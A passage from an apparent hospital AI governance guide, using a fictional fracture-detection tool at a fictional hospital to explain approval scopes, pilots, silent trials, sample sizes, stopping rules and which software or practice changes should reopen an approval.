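| Manufacturer's intended purpose | To mark suspected fractures on X-rays of adults' arms and legs |
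| Approved purpose | To prompt a second look at X-rays of adults' wrists and ankles |
| Not approved for | Patients under 18, other bones, or ruling out a fracture |
| Site and equipment | Main emergency department, X-ray rooms 1 and 2 |
| Permitted users | Emergency doctors and nurse practitioners who have completed the training |
| Evidence | Local validation on 1,500 past X-rays, 300 of them with fractures. The software found 276 of the 300 (92%) and wrongly marked 84 of the other 1,200 (7%). In patients aged 75 or over it found 60 of 72 fractures (83%). |
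| Conditions | Clinicians read the X-ray before they see the marks. A doctor reads every unmarked X-ray of a patient aged 75 or over before the patient goes home. A radiologist reports every X-ray within 24 hours. |
| Monitoring | Monthly comparison with the radiologists' reports. The owner calls a review if the software finds fewer than 88% of fractures over three months. |
| If the software fails | Staff read X-rays without it |
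| Sign-offs | Information governance, cybersecurity, data science, clinical safety, ethics committee |
| Next reviews | February, May and November 2027, then yearly |
| Documents | Data protection assessment, hazard log, validation report, training record |

Northfield has approved the software for fewer uses than Lamp Imaging sells it for, because Northfield tested it only on wrists and ankles. The rule for older patients also comes from the test. Patients aged 75 or over had 24% of all the fractures but 12 of the 24 that the software missed, so the absence of a mark is less reassuring for them.

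Under this entry, a trained nurse practitioner may use the software for a 40-year-old's ankle but not for a 10-year-old's wrist. A colleague at Northfield's minor injuries unit may not use it until the hospital has tested it there, because the unit has a different make of X-ray machine. If Lamp Imaging releases a chest version under the same name, that version needs its own assessment and entry.

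## Permission for a pilot

Northfield needs a pilot approval to find out whether FractureLamp works on the minor injuries unit's X-ray machine. The approval fixes the dates, the site, the patients, the users and what they may do with the output. It might cover ten weeks from 1 February 2027, adults' wrists and ankles, and six trained nurse practitioners. The nurse practitioners must read each X-ray before they see the software's marks, and they may not send anyone home on the grounds that the software found nothing. After the ten weeks, the hospital lists the new use, extends the pilot to another fixed date, or stops.

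The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Adopters guidance*, which several national bodies publish jointly for the NHS, also calls for a data-collection plan, clear criteria for success or failure, and defined roles for the hospital and the developer. A trial without such criteria is just ordinary use of an unlisted system. One way to check for them is to ask, before the trial starts, which result would make the hospital switch the system off.

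### Pilot, evaluation or research

A pilot may count as research even if the hospital has permitted it, and research usually also needs approval from outside the hospital. In England the Health Research Authority sets the criteria for what counts as research, and the guidance summarises them.

| Activity | Purpose | Main limit or requirement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Audit | To check whether a service meets a defined standard | The standard must already exist |
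| Service evaluation | To find out what standard a service achieves | Only interventions that are well established in the service |
| Service development | To find out what could improve a service | No randomisation |
| Research | To produce knowledge that applies elsewhere | Research approval; the only category that may randomise treatment |
| Clinical investigation of a device with no UKCA or CE mark | To test the device | Notice to MHRA and approval by a research ethics committee |
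| Ordinary use | To treat patients | For AI under a hospital gate, a listing on the approved register |

A pilot of new AI doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. Strictly, it can't be a service evaluation, because new software is not well established. Service development is the closer category. Whether the pilot counts as research depends largely on its purpose. It probably does if Northfield wants to tell other hospitals how accurate FractureLamp is, but probably doesn't if Northfield only wants to decide what to do in its own unit. The position is clearer for a product with no UKCA or CE mark. If the work is a clinical investigation, the hospital has to notify the regulator, even if it calls the work a pilot.

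A pilot's purpose can also change after it starts. Clinical Excellence Queensland's *Transforming healthcare at CHQ using AI-scribes* describes a project at Queensland Children's Hospital that began as a quality improvement evaluation and later became a research cohort study. The Australian New Zealand Clinical Trials Registry (ANZCTR) lists the study as "Interventional". A hospital should therefore ask again whether a pilot counts as research whenever the team adds a new aim or decides to publish.

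American hospitals make a similar distinction between research and quality improvement, and some apply it more carefully than others. *Navigating Collective Bargaining Barriers to the Implementation of AI Scribe Technology* reports a pilot whose leaders sought no ethics review because the work served only local improvement and an earlier pilot with the same scribe had gone without review too. The second reason is weak, since the earlier team may have been wrong. A scribe pilot at Hawaii Pacific Health also went ahead as quality improvement, but the people running it did not make that decision alone. According to *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, officials of the research institute looked at the pilot and exempted it.

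In England, the team treating a patient can usually rely on implied consent to use confidential information for that patient's direct care. The guidance says that testing a technology, before or after deployment, is not direct care. A hospital therefore needs another legal basis for using identifiable records in a test, even if no clinician sees the result.

### From past cases to live use

*A Framework for the safe, efficient and effective implementation, use and maintenance*, the AI guidance for NHS organisations in London, sets out a common path for AI projects. The path starts with a list of problems, and a product that might solve one of them goes to a proof of concept. The aim at this stage is to "fail fast and fail early". The hospital tries the product without fully connecting it to other systems, using anonymised test data where it can. With an AI scribe, for instance, it checks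 whether clinicians find the summaries useful.

A product that passes can move to a pilot, which must have an end date, a list of intended benefits and an evaluation plan that yields enough information on costs for a business case. After the pilot, the hospital either withdraws the product or moves it into routine use and continues to monitor it. If other NHS organisations already use the product, a desk review of their results can replace the proof of concept and sometimes the pilot. A desk review would not help Northfield's minor injuries unit much unless one of those organisations had the same make of X-ray machine.

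The London framework gives little detail on how to measure accuracy. The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Setting up an 'implementation and governance framework'* gives a more detailed account, based on the experience of a consultant radiologist in breast screening. She wanted AI to help prioritise breast and chest scans, but her trust decided it needed a formal process before starting any AI project. Executives approved a vision for AI in the hospital and helped assemble a working group of clinicians and staff from digital services, contracts, information governance and research. A second group met monthly to manage the projects. With outside funding, the team spent two years learning from national studies how to run local pilots. Each project had a detailed plan, an entry on a shared dashboard and a formal close-down.

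For the first pilots, the team mapped the whole clinical pathway, then tested the software's accuracy on past scans from the trust's own patients and equipment. Next, radiologists tried it in silent mode alongside their normal work. When the software missed something that a person had caught, the team asked the company for an explanation and changes. The case study is one person's account and gives no accuracy figures, so it is a useful example of how to organise a pilot but provides little evidence of how well the software worked.

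**Past cases.** Northfield would begin by running FractureLamp on old X-rays from the minor injuries unit and comparing its marks with the radiologists' reports, which is quick and can't harm anyone. The national guidance recommends checking subgroups of the local population separately and making sure results arrive fast enough for the workflow. But a system often does better on past cases than on new ones. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a systematic review, describes performance drops when researchers moved from past cases to prospective tests at several sites, although the tools still seemed to help high-risk patients. Only 8 of its 20 studies had tested a system live or prospectively.

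**The silent trial.** Next, the software runs on live cases while clinicians cannot see its output. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) also calls this a "shadow trial". In *The silent trial*, Kwong and colleagues (2022) used one to test a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have a blockage. The area under the curve fell from 0.90 to 0.50, so if the hospital had gone straight from past cases to the ward, doctors would have seen predictions no better than guessing. The team found that the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had shifted. After they corrected for this, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further sets of silent-trial data.

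A silent trial can't show what clinicians will do with the output. *AI as an intervention* recommends it for measuring how a model behaves under real conditions, but leaves the effect on patients to further prospective tests, ideally randomised. If the silent software marks a fracture that the nurse has missed and nobody looks until the trial ends, the patient may go untreated for weeks. Checking at once would avoid that delay, but the trial would no longer be entirely silent. Northfield could have a radiologist who isn't treating the patients check the disagreements every day, and count each patient found this way as one whom the nurse had missed.

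Hospitals do not yet have an agreed way to run silent trials. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) summarises a review that found huge variation and no formal guidelines. Some trials reported measures of no clinical use. The researchers want silent trials to become mandatory. Until there is a standard method, a supplier's statement that its product "passed a silent trial" means little unless the supplier also gives the measure and the pass mark.

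In **supervised use**, clinicians see the output, and the hospital keeps an extra check in place. At Northfield, the nurse would record a first reading, look at the software's marks, and record a final reading. A radiologist would report every X-ray the same day. These records show how often the software helped a nurse find a fracture and how often it led a nurse to abandon a correct reading, neither of which a silent trial can measure.

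After the pilot, the hospital decides what to do with the system by comparing the results with the criteria it wrote down at the start. Listing the system in the register is one of the options, and the entry should cover only what the pilot tested.

### How many fractures are enough

Suppose FractureLamp finds 45 of the first 50 fractures in the minor injuries unit. Its sensitivity, the share of fractures that it finds, is 90% in this sample. With so few fractures, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%. The tool could plausibly miss as few as one fracture in 25 or as many as one in five.

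A standard formula gives the number of fractures needed for a chosen margin of error:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the expected sensitivity and d is the margin. With p = 0.9 and d = 0.05, n is 138.3, so Northfield needs about 139 fractures to estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points. If one X-ray in ten shows a fracture, it needs about 1,390 X-rays. A unit that takes 20 wrist and ankle X-rays a day would need 70 days, so the invented pilot lasts ten weeks.

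Even ten weeks is too short to answer some questions. In Northfield's earlier validation, patients aged 75 or over had 24% of the fractures, and FractureLamp did worse on these. The pilot would include about 33 such fractures. If the software found 28 of them, the interval for its sensitivity would run from about 69% to 93%, which is too wide to be much use. Collecting 139 fractures in this age group would take about 5,800 X-rays and more than nine months.

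It is usually better to answer this sort of question from the archive, where staff can find several hundred past fractures in older patients without waiting for new cases. The live pilot can then focus on what the archive can't show, such as whether nurses read X-rays better with the system's marks. A pilot for a condition rarer than a broken wrist may never collect enough cases at one hospital, so several hospitals would have to pool theirs.

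### Two scribe trials in South Australia

In September 2025 the South Australian Government (2025) announced trials of AI scribes at two public health networks, both with consent from patients or their families. Central Adelaide was testing AU Scribe, a tool it had helped develop, in emergency and urgent care. The trial had started in August at the Queen Elizabeth Hospital and was already expanding after positive feedback from clinicians. The government expected 500 patients to take part over six weeks.

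Doctors in the Central Adelaide trial kept writing their usual notes. This protects patients, because a faulty AI note doesn't have to be the only record, and it gives evaluators something to compare the AI notes with. But because doctors still write full notes, this design can't directly test whether the AI saves them time, which is its main promised benefit.

The Women's and Children's network chose a commercial AI scribe for its child development clinics. The protocol, *A medical algorithmic audit framework for evaluating the safety, equity, and quality*, describes a silent trial in which the AI drafts notes alongside the clinicians' own. Researchers compare the accuracy of the final documents and, separately, the time needed to review them, so they can estimate the time saved before anyone relies on the AI's notes. They would need a further test to find out whether the network could then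 book more appointments, as the government hoped.

Nine months after the announcement, the Commission on Excellence and Innovation in Health's *Testing an AI scribe in South Australian emergency care* (2026) described AU Scribe as being in its "early Proof of Value stage". The update gave no end date and no results from the six-week phase.

### A language model in the health record

The best-documented pilot of a general language model comes from Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant that runs on the hospital's own servers and opens inside the health record. It answers doctors' questions using the patient's notes and the medical literature, and lists its sources. The ethics committee classified the project as a "practice study",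 so the hospital could use the assistant in live care without a formal clinical trial protocol.

Twenty-eight senior physicians from nine specialties tried it for a month. Eighteen used it daily and five gave up after a first look. They started 482 conversations, mostly to summarise records or find facts in them. But they began 121 conversations, a quarter of the total, by asking for a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that might explain the patient's symptoms.

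The committee's decision is defensible. Use of the assistant was optional, doctors could check its sources, and it could open only records that the doctor was already allowed to see. The hospital wanted to know whether doctors would use the assistant, and collected no data on patients' outcomes.

However, the hospital also notified the assistant to the Belgian regulator as an in-house medical device, and put it in class IIa, above the lowest risk class. Griot and colleagues call the tool "non-interventional", which is hard to reconcile with one of their own examples. When a doctor asked why a patient's oxygen level had dropped, the assistant suggested tuberculosis among other causes. The doctor commented that the team had not considered tuberculosis and would now rule it out. The suggestion therefore changed the patient's care, possibly much for the better.

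Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu (2025), in *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?*, sort such projects more strictly. They divide hospital AI into standard, innovative and experimental use according to the risk of introducing it, and ask for research ethics approval for the last two. They did not assess the Brussels assistant, but a new language model answering diagnostic questions about real inpatients would probably count as at least innovative. The project also seems to fit the English definition of research, because Griot and colleagues present their work as a "replicable model" for other hospitals, although a Belgian committee did not have to follow that definition.

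So the classification seems sound for finding and summarising records, but doubtful for diagnosis. The committee could have allowed the work with records and asked for a research protocol for diagnosis. It could also have required a new decision after the month, once the hospital knew how often doctors were asking for diagnoses.

The lack of a protocol probably did more damage at the end of the pilot than at the start. Griot and colleagues report no comparison group and no threshold for success. The doctors rated only 47 of 815 answers, 22 of them negatively. People tend to rate what annoys them, so these ratings may overstate the share of bad answers. The positive ratings are not very reassuring, though, because one came with a comment that the assistant had got the details of an eye operation wrong. The full system, including documents from outside the hospital, ran only in the last week.

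The hospital nonetheless extended the assistant to physicians, nurses and students across all departments after a short round of checks. The pilot had not tested it with nurses or students. Over the next five months, 1,028 people used it, and the share of answers that anyone rated fell below 1%.

Griot and colleagues argue that measuring outcomes or time savings would have needed a controlled study, which they considered inappropriate for a first deployment. That is fair, but a few doctors could have checked 200 randomly chosen answers against the records without a control group, giving the hospital an error rate to base its decision on. Griot and colleagues recommend random sampling for the future.

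### Pilots that never end and never fail

Sceptics say that a pilot is just a slower way to approve a system. This is partly true, according to the London framework, because many organisations run pilots without clear end points or criteria and so keep products that may not be good value. Staff get used to a tool, nobody wants to be the one to remove it, and the pilot quietly becomes routine use. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found little direct evidence on how organisations retire AI models in practice.

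Most published pilots of AI scribes report good results. Great Ormond Street Hospital for Children (GOSH) led a study at nine NHS sites and reported that clinicians spent 23.5% more of the appointment interacting directly with patients. Metro North Health's *AI scribe pilot supporting patient-centred care* (2026) reports that letters from a Queensland hospital to family doctors went out within a day instead of after 44 days. Stanton, Brogan and Pushparajah found that administration time fell for ten clinicians in a London child mental health clinic.

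In Hawke's Bay, New Zealand, ten emergency clinicians tried an AI scribe for two months and saw on average one extra patient per shift (McBeth, 2025, *AI tool boosts ED productivity in Hawke's Bay*). By March 2026 the tool was live in every emergency department in the country, with 1,250 clinicians using it. The health service was seeking approval for another 1,000 or so licences, mostly for mental health teams (McBeth, 2026, *1250 ED clinicians nationwide using AI-powered scribe*). A psychiatric interview is very different from a consultation about a sprained ankle, so psychiatric use looks like a new use that deserves its own pilot.

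The results may be good because scribes do save time, but none of these headline figures measures errors in the notes. Before-and-after comparisons with keen volunteers also tend to make a tool look better than it is, and successful pilots are more likely to get a press release. Stronger study designs also produce mostly positive results. In *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, Han, Acosta and colleagues found that 70 of 86 trials reported a positive result on their main measure. But pilots don't always succeed. Kwong and colleagues' model failed its first silent trial, and only three of the nine NHS projects that Carroll and colleagues counted clearly showed a benefit.

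The remedies are easy to apply if the hospital adopts them before the pilot starts. The first is an automatic expiry date. On 11 April 2027, the IT department removes the six nurses' access to FractureLamp in the minor injuries unit unless the hospital has decided otherwise, so anyone who wants to keep the tool has to make the case for it. The London framework lets a pilot continue while the hospital considers the business case. This is sensible for a useful tool, but without a deadline the pilot could continue indefinitely. The hospital could prevent this by allowing only one extension, with the same limits and a fixed end date.

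Success criteria need a date and a pass mark that allows for chance. Northfield might require FractureLamp to find at least 119 of 139 fractures, or about 86%. A tool that finds 90% of fractures on average would pass this test about 96% of the time, and one that finds 80% would pass about 6% of the time. If the hospital set the pass mark at 90%, the first tool would fail about half the time by chance. Northfield should also require the nurses' final readings to be better than their first ones, because an accurate tool may still not help them.

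A stopping rule is for harm too urgent to leave until the end of the ten weeks. Northfield could suspend the pilot if two patients go home with a fracture after a nurse abandons a correct reading because the software showed no mark. For overall accuracy, it is better to schedule one interim check in advance, say after five weeks. Someone who looks at the running total every morning will eventually see a bad stretch that is only chance, or a good one that tempts them to finish early.

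Someone other than the clinician who proposed the pilot should apply these rules, and the hospital should report the result whatever it is. London hospitals are asked to tell a regional AI lead how a proof of concept went, even if they withdrew the product. A hospital that is later offered the same product can then find out that another hospital has already tried it.

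## What counts as a fundamental change

Northfield approved FractureLamp 3.2 partly because it found 276 of 300 fractures on the hospital's own X-rays. If Lamp Imaging releases version 3.3, or Northfield replaces an X-ray machine, someone has to judge whether that result still holds. If it doesn't, the change is fundamental and Northfield has to decide again whether to approve FractureLamp.

### How hospitals word the rule

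Few hospital policies define which changes reopen an approval. Those that mention changes mostly use the word "material" without explaining it. One of the clearest rules in force is in Mount Sinai's *MSHS AI Implementation and Use Policy* (2025), which governs a large health system in New York. It calls for a new evaluation if "either the AI Tool or its intended use within MSHS materially changes".

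Mount Sinai approves each use of a tool separately and lists the approved scope, so staff can recognise a new use fairly easily. A change to the tool itself is harder to judge, because the policy doesn't explain "materially". It defines an AI tool as software that "can independently change its own analytical methods". Read literally, the definition covers only software that may be changing all the time, and leaves out the many medical products whose models stay fixed between updates. Mount Sinai probably didn't intend that, since it applies the policy to "all AI technologies".

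The most specific wording is in a sample policy for hospital boards by lawyers at the Canadian firm Osler. *Governing AI in Ontario hospitals* (Watts, Newell and Ip, 2026) proposes that a material change to a tool's "autonomy, intended use, or underlying model" may require the hospital to classify and approve it again. Autonomy is a useful addition because a scribe that starts sending referrals by itself is more dangerous than one that only drafts them, even if the model is the same. But the list omits changes in patients and equipment, and the word "may" means the hospital does not have to reassess the tool.

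The sample policy also requires a one-page safety case for each higher-risk system, listing the main risks and what the hospital relies on to reduce each one. Watts and colleagues intend this page for the original approval, but the hospital could also use it to assess changes by checking whether the new version weakens any of the safeguards.

Some hospitals do not use a general definition. Mayne names particular changes: the owner of an existing system must have any generative AI add-on assessed, and scribe suppliers may not add diagnoses or management plans without at least class 2a device approval. These rules are narrow but clear. In Taiwan, the *Proposed AI Implementation Process* of China Medical University Hospital (CMUH) gives each system a limited period of use. To get an extension, the applicant must submit performance results before the period ends. A system that the committee has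 retired can be resubmitted for a new trial after retraining or adjustment. Reviewing the results at the end of each period can reveal changes that nobody noticed, though possibly months after they happened.

A process designed for new purchases can miss changes to existing tools. Swansea Bay University Health Board uses a flow chart to ask clinicians whether they are introducing AI or a new procedure. A doctor whose existing tool had updated automatically would probably answer no to both.

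### The legal tests

Regulators also have to decide which changes matter, because some require the manufacturer to go through another assessment.

| Law | Change that counts | Usual consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act ("substantial modification") | One that the provider did not plan in the original assessment, and that affects compliance with the rules for high-risk AI or alters the intended purpose | New conformity assessment |
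| EU medical device law | One that could affect the safety or performance of a certified device, or its conditions of use | Approval by the notified body, the organisation that certified it |
| US device law, main clearance route | One that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change in intended use | New submission to the FDA |

EU device law uses the phrase "significant change" in a narrower setting. Devices certified under the previous legislation can stay on the market for a transitional period only if their design and intended purpose do not change significantly. Under European guidance on this rule, a changed algorithm or a new diagnostic feature is significant, but a bug fix or a security update usually is not. Under the FDA's software guidance, a change that only strengthens cybersecurity and has no other effect on the device likewise does not require a new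 submission.

These tests all concern the product and its manufacturer's intended use for it. The hospital's test has to be wider, because if Northfield stops having a radiologist check X-rays, Lamp Imaging has changed nothing and has nothing to submit. In other cases, the hospital's test can be narrower. A new FractureLamp module for shoulders might need a regulator's review, but Northfield uses the software only on wrists and ankles, so it has little to decide if it can keep the module switched off.

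### Predetermined change control plans

Manufacturers often update AI products several times a year, and requiring a new submission each time would delay good updates as well as bad ones. A predetermined change control plan lets the regulator review a set of future changes in advance. The FDA published its final guidance on these plans in December 2024. The American Hospital Association's notice *FDA finalizes recommendations simplifying approval process for medical devices that use AI* summarises the three parts of a plan, which are the first three steps below. Lamp Imaging's plan is fictional.

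1. Lamp Imaging describes the changes it expects to make, such as retraining the model on X-rays from new makes of machine.
2. It sets out how it will develop, test and release each retrained version. For example, a new version must find at least 90% of the fractures in a fixed test set.
3. It assesses the effects of the changes, including what could go wrong.
4. The FDA reviews the plan together with the product.
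5. Lamp Imaging later retrains the model and runs the tests. If the new version passes, the company can release it without another submission. If it fails, or if the change was not in the plan, the plan gives no permission.

The EU AI Act has a similar exception. When a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider specified in advance and included in the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications. Britain has not yet written plans for pre-specified changes into its device regulations, although the MHRA supports their use.

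In February 2026 MHRA held a workshop on what the limits of a plan should be. It was part of the AI Airlock, a programme in which the regulator works directly with developers to see how current rules perform (MHRA, *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report*). MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* records the participants' views, not the regulator's policy. The participants discussed three products: a tool that summarises patients' records for NHS clinicians, a tool that pharmacies use to sort suspicious skin lesions, and Eye2Gene, a research tool that looks for inherited eye disease in retinal scans.

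MHRA brought a draft flow chart with three stages. A manufacturer would ask whether a change alters the intended purpose, then what it does to the product or model, then how it affects risk and what the regulator should do about it. Participants agreed that a plan should not cover a change that alters the intended purpose or raises the device's risk class. They thought a move from adults to children would probably be significant. They disagreed about products originally intended for "all patients", because on paper such a product never gains a new population.

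**Retraining** is the most natural use of a plan. UK datasets contain few images of skin lesions on darker skin, so the pharmacy tool may do worse for those patients. Participants supported, in principle, a plan to retrain the model to close such gaps, provided its performance stayed within set limits. Eye2Gene was a harder case because its developers want to add genes over time, which makes a fixed test set less representative. But if they update the test set as well, they can no longer compare the new version with the old one on the same terms.

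Swapping the language model inside a product would probably fall outside a plan in most cases. The maker of the record summariser can change several layers: the language model, the rules for using it, the background documents it receives, and its settings. Participants thought that small changes to the prompt (the standing instructions to the model) might fit within a plan. They considered switching to a different version of the underlying model riskier.

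Their caution seems right, because a plan depends on predicting what a change will do, and a new language model can differ from the old one in unintended ways. The MHRA has also warned that AI systems may have capabilities beyond their validated scope. Testing is harder too, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Checking that the new model reproduces the old answers is therefore not enough, and the manufacturer has to measure how often its summaries invent facts, omit important ones or emphasise the wrong ones.

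The argument for letting a plan cover the swap is that companies retire old language models, so a manufacturer may have to make the swap anyway. A plan with thorough tests might then be safer than a rushed submission. The participants' wording, "in most cases", leaves some room for such a plan, but nobody has yet shown what it would contain.

### Changes that the regulator has already cleared

A plan lets the manufacturer release a new version, but it does not show that the version works at Northfield. For example, Lamp Imaging could retrain FractureLamp and produce a version that is better at finding fractures in younger patients but worse in older ones.

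| Share of fractures found | Version 3.2 | Retrained version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients under 75 | 95% | 97% |
| Patients aged 75 or over | 83% | 73% |
| Overall, in the company's test set (10% of fractures in older patients) | 93.8% | 94.6% |
| Overall, at Northfield (24% of fractures in older patients) | 92.1% | 91.2% |

The new version passes Lamp Imaging's test and looks like an improvement, but at Northfield it is slightly worse overall and much worse for older patients. Northfield requires a doctor to read older patients' unmarked X-rays before they go home. This rule would limit the harm, but the hospital adopted it when the software missed 17% of older patients' fractures, and the new version misses 27%.

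A better plan would have set a minimum for each age group, which would protect older patients everywhere. Northfield can ask before buying whether the plan sets these minimums. But no plan can cover every local difference. Participants in the Airlock workshop thought that if performance changes for reasons outside the product, the manufacturer's monitoring or local governance should deal with it, not the plan.

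Watts and colleagues suggest that the hospital's inventory record whether a licensed product has a change control plan and how often the manufacturer expects to update the product. They also suggest that the contract require the vendor to notify the hospital before deploying any update to the model. The hospital then knows when it buys the product that new versions will follow, and can set aside staff time to test them.

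### Five questions about a change

A hospital can treat a change as fundamental if the original evidence no longer supports the approval, whether the change is to the model, its purpose, the patients, the human check or the surrounding equipment.

Something on that list is always changing, so whether a change is fundamental depends mostly on the last part of the question. Whoever answers it should be able to point to a result or condition in the register entry that no longer holds. "Model" has to include everything that turns the input into the output, such as the alert threshold or the prompt. Otherwise a supplier can change what clinicians see and truthfully report that the model is the same.

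| Change | What is different | Sensible response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retraining on new data | Model | Re-test on past cases, then re-approve if the results differ in a way that matters |
| New language model in a product | Model | Re-approve |
| Summarising added to a scribe that only transcribed | Purpose, and usually the model | Re-approve; keep the feature off until then |
| New make of scanner | Equipment | Test on the new scanner before using the AI with it |
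| Use on children | Patients | Re-approve, after a pilot if evidence is thin |
| Removal of the second reader | Human check | Re-approve, even though the software is identical |
| Security patch | Usually nothing relevant | Install, run a fixed set of cases and log the result |
| Drift with no software change | Patients, equipment or practice | Investigate, then re-approve or suspend if accuracy falls below the agreed limit |

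When a system is retrained, the hospital can easily run the old and new versions on the same archived X-rays and look at where they disagree. Suppose the new version finds 270 of Northfield's 300 fractures, compared with 276 before. It misses 18 that the old version found, and finds 12 that the old version missed. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time, so the lower total is weak evidence that the new one is worse. A radiologist should still look at the 18, because the total wouldn't show whether most of them were, for example, broken wrists in older patients.

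**A new language model.** Northfield can't repeat this exercise as easily with a summariser, because two correct summaries may share few sentences. Clinicians have to grade a sample of summaries from each model against the original records, ideally without knowing which model wrote each one. This is close to the work of the original approval, so the hospital may as well treat it as re-approval.

**An added summarising feature** is a new use, even if the supplier delivers it as a free upgrade. MHRA does not treat a scribe as a medical device just because it summarises, so the upgrade may not involve a device regulator. Mayne's list of expected device classes puts transcribing tools in class 1 and summarising tools in class 2a. Though the list is out of date, it reflects a real difference in risk.

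**Use on children** is the clearest case in the table. Children's bones have growth plates, bands of cartilage that can look like fractures on an X-ray, and Northfield tested FractureLamp only on adults. Even a lot of evidence from adults is little help in estimating how often the software would mark a fracture in a child's healthy wrist.

Suppose the nurse and the software together miss 5 of every 100 fractures, and the radiologist, as second reader, finds 4 of those 5 within a day. If the hospital stops the radiologist's check to save money, the number of fractures that everyone misses rises from 1 to 5 in every 100. This change will not appear in supplier reports or software updates.

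Human review can also weaken without anyone deciding to change it. Workshop participants doubted that clinicians would keep reviewing AI summaries as carefully once they trusted them. They suggested watching for shorter review times and less feedback, but acknowledged that both can have other causes. For example, a doctor may spend less time on each summary because they have become faster at reviewing.

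A security patch should not have to wait for a committee, because the delay leaves the hospital open to attack. With conventional image software, staff can run the software on a few hundred stored X-rays before and after the patch and compare the marks it makes. If the marks are all the same, the evidence for approval still applies; otherwise, the supplier has changed more than security and needs to explain what. Workshop participants wanted clearer guidance on when patches and bug fixes stop being routine maintenance, and this test would settle many cases.

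**Drift** is hard to cover with a rule that applies only when the product or its use changes. If a new population moves into the area, neither the tool nor its intended use has changed under Mount Sinai's wording. Mount Sinai relies on regular reviews to catch drift, at least quarterly during the first 24 months for tools used in patient care. WA Health requires monitoring plans that detect shifts in performance and verify that a system still meets its acceptance criteria. The simplest solution is to write the limit into the approval, as Northfield did with its 88% minimum, so that nobody needs to identify the cause before acting.

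### A lower threshold at Northfield

Some of the most important changes don't alter the model. FractureLamp gives each X-ray a score and marks a fracture if the score is above a threshold. Suppose version 3.3 has the same model but a lower threshold, so the software marks fractures on more X-rays.

In round numbers close to those in Northfield's validation, the old threshold gives a sensitivity and specificity of 90% each. Specificity is the share of X-rays without a fracture that the software leaves unmarked. The new threshold raises sensitivity to 95% and lowers specificity to 80%. Out of 1,000 X-rays, 100 show a fracture.

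| In 1,000 X-rays | Old threshold | New threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fractures found | 90 | 95 |
| Fractures missed | 10 | 5 |
| False alarms | 90 | 180 |
| All marks | 180 | 275 |
| Share of marks that are correct | 50% | 35% |

The new threshold produces 18 more false alarms for each additional fracture found. If a nurse spends two minutes on each false alarm, the change adds three hours of work per 1,000 X-rays. Halving the number of fractures the software misses may well justify that extra work.

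But the gain depends on nurses continuing to take the marks seriously. Suppose they currently act on 95% of the correct marks. At the old threshold, the software finds 90 fractures and the nurses act on about 86. At the more sensitive threshold, it finds 95. If the additional false alarms make the nurses act on only 90% of the correct marks, they still act on about 86 fractures, but with more work. If their trust falls any further, they will act on fewer fractures than before the change.

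This is a fundamental change, because Northfield's approval rested on a rate of false alarms that has now doubled. Northfield's monitoring would not catch it, because the hospital calls a review only when the software flags too few fractures, and it is now flagging more. The vendor could also truthfully write in the release notes that the AI model is unchanged.

The right decision depends on the hospital. At Northfield a radiologist reports every X-ray within 24 hours, so most of the five extra fractures would have been found the next day anyway. A small hospital where the radiologist's report takes a week would gain more from the lower threshold. This is a good reason for the hospital to make the decision, even when the manufacturer may ship either setting.

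Re-approval does not have to take long. If Northfield kept the scores from its original 1,500 X-rays, its data team could work out the accuracy at any threshold in an afternoon, and would need a live test only to see how the nurses react.

KHI's template has an optional clause that requires the chief medical officer to approve any change to "AI alert thresholds or sensitivity settings" in the health record, and the hospital to record the date of the last threshold review. The clause is in the module on predictive alerts, such as sepsis scores. The module on diagnostic and radiology AI has no equivalent, although a threshold works the same way in both.

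### How the hospital finds out

A hospital can apply these rules only if it knows about the change. WA Health's contract terms require the vendor to notify the contract manager when it releases a new or updated AI-based feature. The terms also make vendors declare any AI and let the customer opt out of it.

The opt-out matters most because it lets the hospital keep a new feature off until it has made a decision. A hospital that is only told about the feature may be unable to stop clinicians from using it.

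The terms have some gaps. A vendor could meet the notice requirement by telling the hospital on the day of release, which leaves no time for testing. It might not regard retraining or a new threshold as an "updated feature", and so might not announce it. Opting out of a feature is also different from refusing a new version of one the hospital relies on, and a cloud supplier may keep only one version running. The notice goes to a contract manager, who has to recognise its clinical importance and pass it on to the system's owner.

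Other contract terms fill some of these gaps. KHI's sample clause requires advance notice and covers changes to data handling and security. Watts and colleagues want notice early enough for the hospital to assess the clinical, operational and regulatory effects, both when an algorithm changes and when an AI system is withdrawn. A good clause would combine these terms, specify the notice period in days, and list the changes that always require notice: retraining, a different underlying model, a new threshold or prompt, and a new feature.

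Hospitals should ask vendors about updates before signing a contract, because a vendor that can't describe how it retrains its model is unlikely to give useful notice when it does so. Valley Health System in New Jersey requires vendors to complete a questionnaire that includes questions about their retraining processes, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How do hospitals define ‘safe to deploy’ for AI?*.

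Hospitals can't count on the law to get them this information. In March 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked what the British government was doing to make AI vendors inform the MHRA, NHS trusts and clinicians of significant changes to their models. The health minister named no existing duty to do so, and pointed to a national commission that was considering a new framework for regulating AI in healthcare (Merron, 2026, *NHS*). Participants in the Airlock workshop asked for clearer rules on which updates manufacturers must tell users about.

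A vendor that builds a summariser on another firm's language model may not be able to see every change that firm makes to the model. The hospital can ask the vendor to keep using one version of the model, or at least to run a standard set of cases every week and report unexpected differences in the output.

The hospital itself makes many of the other changes, such as installing a new scanner, altering a rota or opening a clinic for a new group of patients. The people who make these decisions may not know that an AI system depends on them. It would help to add a question to the forms for buying equipment and redesigning services, asking which AI systems use the machine or rely on the member of staff concerned. Staff can answer it quickly if a register records each system's site, equipment and conditions of use.

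### Setting the trigger

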